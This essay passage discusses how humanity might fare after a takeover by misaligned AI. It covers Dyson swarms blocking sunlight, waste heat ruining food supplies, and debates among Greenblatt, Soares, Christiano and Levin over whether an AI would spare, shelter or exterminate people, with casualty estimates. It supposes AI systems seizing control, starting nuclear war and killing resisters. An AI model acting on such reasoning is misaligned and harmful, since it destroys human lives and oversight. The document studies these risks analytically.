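Growth in space could instead darken the Earth, if solar collectors around the Sun blocked its light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a vast group of such collectors. They assume that the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and that a tenth of that power launches material into space. Half the material is suitable for collectors, which take five years to make and put in place. Each new collector supplies more power for mining, so the work speeds up.

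On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four. The finished collectors could cover a whole sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg do not discuss what would happen to sunlight on Earth. If the machines spread the collectors evenly and left no gap for Earth, the fraction of sunlight Earth lost would equal the fraction of the sphere they covered. People would notice almost nothing for most of the project. Then the Sun would go dark within a few years, though somewhat later than the mining schedule alone would imply, because each collector takes five years to make.

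The swarm's collectors would give off much of the captured energy as infrared radiation, which might keep the Earth from freezing solid. By a rough calculation, the surface would average between about −20 °C and 5 °C, depending on how much energy the swarm sent elsewhere. People with fuel and warm clothes could survive the cold, but plants would have almost no light.

*Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* gives a different timetable, estimating that a swarm based around Mars could generate about 18 terawatts within fifty years. That is less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output, so the swarm would not noticeably shade the Earth. The difference comes largely from how freely the machines can copy themselves.

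The position of the collectors also matters. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a sphere of solar cells would have to lie beyond Earth's orbit to keep the cells cool enough to work well and give life on Earth a chance of surviving. He calculates that a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

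An AI using solar cells might therefore benefit from building where they would be more efficient and where construction would do people less harm. But collectors at that distance need about 30 times the area to catch as much sunlight as collectors near Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses mirrors and heat engines, which could tolerate the heat closer to the Sun.

### Which foods would last?

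In the waste-heat model with yearly doubling, tropical seaweed farms would be among the first to fail. Where the water is now 28 °C, it would pass the 30 °C limit for *Gracilaria* after about eight and a half years. The hottest inhabited regions would become lethal in their worst weather after about ten and a half years, and typical regions after eleven. Highlands with an extra 9 °C of margin would follow less than a year later. Farmers could keep moving crops uphill and towards the poles, but by the end each move would protect the crops for only a few months.

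Seaweed would do much better under a darkening sky. In the *Ulva* growth formula, it grows at about half its normal rate when the sea loses 90% of its light. If the share of light blocked doubled each year, a crop that could tolerate 90% shade would last ten months longer than one that could tolerate 50%, and total darkness would follow two months after that.

| Food | Rising heat | Fading sunlight | Industry spreading over land and sea |
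|---|---|---|---|
| Field crops | Until the last cool places become too hot | Until the light is too weak or the ground freezes | Until industry takes the last fields |
| Farmed seaweed | Warm sites fail early; cooler seas last longer | Among the last plants to fail | Until floating industry or pollution ruins the coast |
| Sugar from wood; mushrooms | While workers can stay cool | Decades, if the wood does not rot | Until industry clears the forests |
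| Protein from gas-fed microbes | While chillers and power last | While gas and equipment last | Until the AI economy takes the gas |
| Stored grain | Up to about ten years, less if warm and damp | Up to about ten years | Until someone takes or destroys the stores |

Even the foods that look safest, those that need no sunlight, all draw on stocks that a growing industry might also use. The gas that could feed bacteria for centuries at today's scale would run out within about six years if it fuelled an economy that doubled yearly. The wood that could supply everyone with sugar for decades would power a 640-terawatt industry for three months if burned as fuel.

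## If an AI does not care about people, does it matter how adaptable they are?

If an indifferent AI has complete control and keeps expanding its industry, people's adaptability probably doesn't matter in the long run, because it affects only how long they survive. Even some critics who think extinction is unlikely accept this. They doubt that the AI would be completely indifferent, since sparing people would take very few resources. Adaptability matters more if the AI fails partway, shares power or cares about people very slightly.

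### Why survivors might not last

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* treats a superintelligence as an optimizer, a system that keeps pushing the world towards whatever state it prefers. Most ways of arranging the Earth's matter contain no living people. If the AI prefers one of these, the world moves steadily closer to it as the AI grows, and better farming can only delay extinction. People might survive if the conditions they need happened to suit the AI's projects, but the article considers that unlikely.

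This argument assumes that the AI wants to use everything it can reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that an AI might not want rapid growth, or might dislike change. But if several AIs hold power, one that wants rapid growth is enough to cause it, unless the others stop it. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die, probably from industrial expansion, if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep people alive.

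Soares gives another reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to monitor them all while they tried to evade it. This would be deliberate killing rather than extinction as a side effect, but it would still kill people who had survived the side effects.

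Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter argued that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. These replies show that an AI would have the resources to guard people, but they don't give an indifferent AI a reason to do so if killing them would take even fewer.

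The threat survivors pose to an AI depends on how they live. Villagers with hoes and oxen couldn't build a rival AI for generations. A town that ran its own plant for making protein from gas would have engineers, reliable power and machine shops, so an AI might consider it worth watching. AISafety.info's article accepts that an AI might ignore people in remote places as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. In that case, staying poor would best protect people from attack, but it would leave them dependent on the climate for food.

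### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano guesses that killing all humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thinks the main drawback of sparing them would be delay, because the AI would have to build more carefully to keep the Earth livable. He expects the delay to be closer to a month than a year, but suggests hours or days for people who expect AI to advance as fast as Soares's institute expects. The energy in the biosphere, which Soares emphasises, is negligible by comparison.

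A delay reduces the resources an AI can reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of range. Greenblatt thinks that sparing people would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and from this he estimates that the AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources. In the post and in later comments on it, he compares three things an AI might preserve.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's rough estimate of the cost |
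|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Under 3 years of delay, probably under 1 year |
| Living people, in shelters | Under 1 year of delay, probably under 1 month |
| Digital copies of people's brains | Perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources |

If sparing people would take such a small share of an AI's resources, a very slight motive might be enough. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano notes that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or honouring gods they doubt exist. He thinks an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it.

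*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might produce this slight regard. It compares the AI to humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took almost no resources and was completely safe. With similar regard from an AI, humanity could live well, but with a tiny share of the universe and no prospect of regaining control. A commenter calls this balance very fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them even slightly less than other uses of the same resources.

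An AI could also keep humans alive as part of a trade. Greenblatt thinks it might meet aliens who would pay it to do so. He thinks it might also take part in "acausal trade", in which parties that can't communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other would act. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he would normally count that as death for the people.

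### A cheap thing still needs a reason

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody does something merely because it takes few resources. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that anyone could keep a pile of exactly 41 stones at home, but almost nobody does. The AI would feed humanity only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the same 800 gigawatts.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. If he gave $77 to everyone who asked, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion requests.

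These comparisons refute the claim that an indifferent AI would spare people because the solar system is large, but they don't show that an AI would be indifferent. In the comments on his post, Soares says he was arguing only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and that it would take a further argument to show we should expect such an AI.

The website also points out that hardly anyone gives sugar to the nearest anthill. This partly supports the case for adaptability, because ants do well around people who give them nothing. They feed themselves on what people leave and die only where someone builds over or poisons them. Humans might live similarly while an AI economy covered part of the planet, but not once it had covered or overheated the rest.

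Critics of Greenblatt also doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would spend even a tiny share of its resources on them. One commenter imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI that mildly preferred to keep people alive might likewise choose something else every time.

Another commenter's example can be used to estimate how long an AI would wait to save everyone. Suppose an AI loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Eight billion people are then worth as much to it as eight million stars. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. If each has 100 billion stars, and the AI loses a billionth of the total by waiting a month, it loses 400 billion stars. That is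 50,000 times as many as it would give up for humanity, so it would wait less than a minute. If the loss were a thousand times smaller, it would wait about 15 hours.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of what it has, however rich it becomes. He thinks many people care this way, since even fairly strict utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He finds it plausible, but far from certain, that an AI would have a similar respect for existing beings. Today's systems provide little evidence either way, because none has had to choose between sparing people and gaining resources on that scale.

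### Impatience, rivals and neglect

Even if an AI cares slightly, Greenblatt lists conditions under which it might still let people die. One is impatience. If an AI discounts the future at a yearly rate r, a delay of t years costs it this share of what it values:

share lost = 1 − e^(−r × t)

At a discount rate of 3% a year, which economists might use for a public project, a month's delay reduces the value of a result by 0.25%. That is 2.5 million times Greenblatt's billionth. He treats an AI as impatient if it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay. An AI with a discount rate of 0.0012% a year would lose a millionth, yet it would still value a result 58,000 years from now half as much as the same result today.

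The cost argument therefore works only if the AI is extremely patient. Greenblatt replies that an impatient AI would gain less from a takeover, especially a slow one, and would be more willing to accept a deal from people. That makes a takeover by such an AI less likely, but doesn't help people if one happens.

Competition between AIs could also make a short delay a serious disadvantage. Suppose one AI pauses for a month to protect people while its rival keeps growing. The rival's economy would grow by about 6% in that month if it doubled every year, but would become eight times as large if it doubled every ten days. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because gaining a couple of days could give one side a much larger share of the resources. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, if each could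 check that the others had done so.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, such fights are less dangerous, and his conclusion depends more on that AI being indifferent to people.

An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely manage to do things that take very few resources but are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better. But the AI could have many small concerns, and commenters on his post note that protecting whales, chimpanzees and whole ecosystems along with people would take far more resources than protecting people alone.

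### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Greenblatt has tried to combine these possibilities, and estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, with a 25% chance that nobody would survive. These figures are personal judgements, and he describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
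|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead, or wants something equally bad for them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Unclear, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

For the first row, he gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motive proves insufficient at about 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs would care much more than slightly. Multiplying the 85% chance of a motive by the 85% chance that it is sufficient gives about a 72% chance that people escape mass death from industry. He raises this to around 75% to allow for AIs that don't want to grow fast.

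Much of his confidence comes from trade. In the comments, he gives a 35% chance that an AI itself cares enough, and a 75% chance that others would pay it enough, provided the AI cares about such deals and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and the conditions always held, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agrees that they are correlated, and the conditions might fail, so 85% looks too high on his own figures. He also raised two estimates in the comments, to about 35% for industrial expansion killing more than half of people and about 25% for something like extinction.

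His definition of survival also includes people whom an AI has turned into computer programs with their consent. Such people wouldn't need food or a tolerable climate.

In 2026, John-Clark Levin replied that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or everyone. He expects people to fight back if they see that the oceans are about to boil. They would then either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and that deaths then rise suddenly. He compares an AI takeover to an airliner accident, which usually kills nobody but often kills everyone on board if it kills anyone.

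Overall, Levin forecasts a 63% chance that AI kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. These figures are consistent if every outcome with more than 1% dead follows a takeover and about half of people die in the middle cases. The chance of extinction or a zoo-like remnant after a takeover would then be about 78%, roughly three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction alone.

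The airliner comparison is weak for deaths from hunger, since famines usually kill only some people. Levin's point about overkill is stronger. An AI able to destroy most of the world's harvest might soon be able to destroy all of it, so the death toll would stay middling only if something stopped the AI or changed its plans.

Levin also questions whether an AI would decide what to do by counting the galaxies it could lose. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona. An AI like that might kill people even when this greatly harmed its own interests, or spare them for no good reason.

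### If growth stops or moves to space

Adaptability would help most if people stopped the AI, or its expansion failed, before the damage became too great. In the waste-heat calculation with yearly doubling, people who can withstand twice as much warming gain about a year. Suppose, for illustration, that growth has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, and that the machines then shut down. Surviving for ten years instead of nine would raise people's chance of outlasting the growth from 37% to 40%. If the economy doubled every four months, the same extra tolerance would raise that chance by only about 1.5 percentage points.

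A failed AI takeover might leave people facing a nuclear winter. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes fears that an AI would start a nuclear war as a quick route to power, especially if it worried that a rival might act first. The AI would need only enough robots, factories and power stations to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than 25% of people. Keeping deaths that low in the standard soot case would require both new foods and continued trade. If the AI lost, emergency foods could save billions of people while the soot cleared.

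Growth could also stall because AIs were cautious. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first AIs as capable as humans might oppose building anything smarter, since they couldn't be sure a superintelligence would share their aims. They might delay superintelligence for decades. People would still have AIs of their own during that time, so no AI would have an overwhelming advantage. A commenter thinks such caution is unlikely and expects any capable AI to want faster progress. If the pause did happen, resilient foods could help people through conflicts that damaged power grids or harvests.

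An AI that moved its industry into space would leave people with a damaged planet that might slowly recover. They would need to feed themselves for years, perhaps with fewer factories and a hotter climate. Greenblatt thinks expanding mainly in space would delay the AI's industry by less than three years, so an AI with even a slight motive to do so might choose it. But if the AI later surrounded the Sun with collectors and left no sunlight for Earth, people would have gained only the time it took to build the collectors.

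### If several powers remain

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI that does not care about people might treat them tolerably out of self-interest. In his model, revised in June 2026, an AI wants zinc that humans own and can either buy or steal it. The AI buys the zinc if a government can punish theft severely enough.

Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has rivals. People can leave for a rival if the AI takes too much, so it limits its theft to keep them producing. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them some of their output because it will want to take more next year. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet, since it can't steal them. The worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, leave or persuade to think ahead.

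Adaptability would strengthen people's position in this model. They can leave an AI's territory only if they can live somewhere else, and they have more places to go if they can live in more climates and on more kinds of food. They can also refuse to produce more than they need for themselves, but only if they can survive without the AI's goods.

The model assumes, however, that people make something the AI wants and can't get with fewer resources without them. Soares expects an AI to replace people once it can turn their matter into better trading partners. Land raises a similar problem, because solar panels can earn far more per hectare than maize. Even an AI that took a farmer's whole crop every year would gain by replacing the farm with panels. A patient AI would have more reason to do so, because it would count the extra income from every future year.

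Rival AIs could protect people while competing for human work, then endanger them once the AIs competed for land and energy. Human groups that kept some power would have better reasons than the AIs to protect farmland, and resilient foods would help these groups hold out during a blockade or a war.

### Shelters on a ruined Earth

An AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might do so in whatever way uses the fewest resources. Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in shelters. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, then build them, move people in, and finish using up the planet.

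Energy would not be a serious obstacle. Protein from hydrogen-fed microbes takes about 830 watts per person, and cooling a well-insulated shelter might take another 300, so eight billion people would need roughly 9 terawatts. That is almost half of the world's present energy use, but only 1.4% of the energy used by an economy that had doubled five times, and about one part in 42 trillion of the Sun's output. The AI could also provide repairs and spare parts, the need for which limited BIOS-3 and Biosphere 2.

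People in such shelters would depend on the AI's machines rather than on their own skill at finding food. They would still have bodily needs, such as a complete diet, enough oxygen and air cool enough for sweating to work. They would also have to tolerate confinement for the rest of their lives.

Getting everyone inside in time might be harder. Moving eight billion people in a month means moving about 270 million a day, roughly 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry. An economy many times larger than today's could perhaps do it, but some people would refuse to go, and Levin's argument suggests that some would fight.

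In this case, human adaptability could reduce how long the AI would have to delay its industry to keep people alive. If people could feed themselves outdoors for a year while conditions worsened, the AI could move them into shelters gradually without slowing down. If they began to die within weeks, it would have to pause or leave many of them behind. An AI willing to wait a month might save everyone in either case, but one willing to wait only a few hours might save only the people who could stay alive until the shelters were ready.
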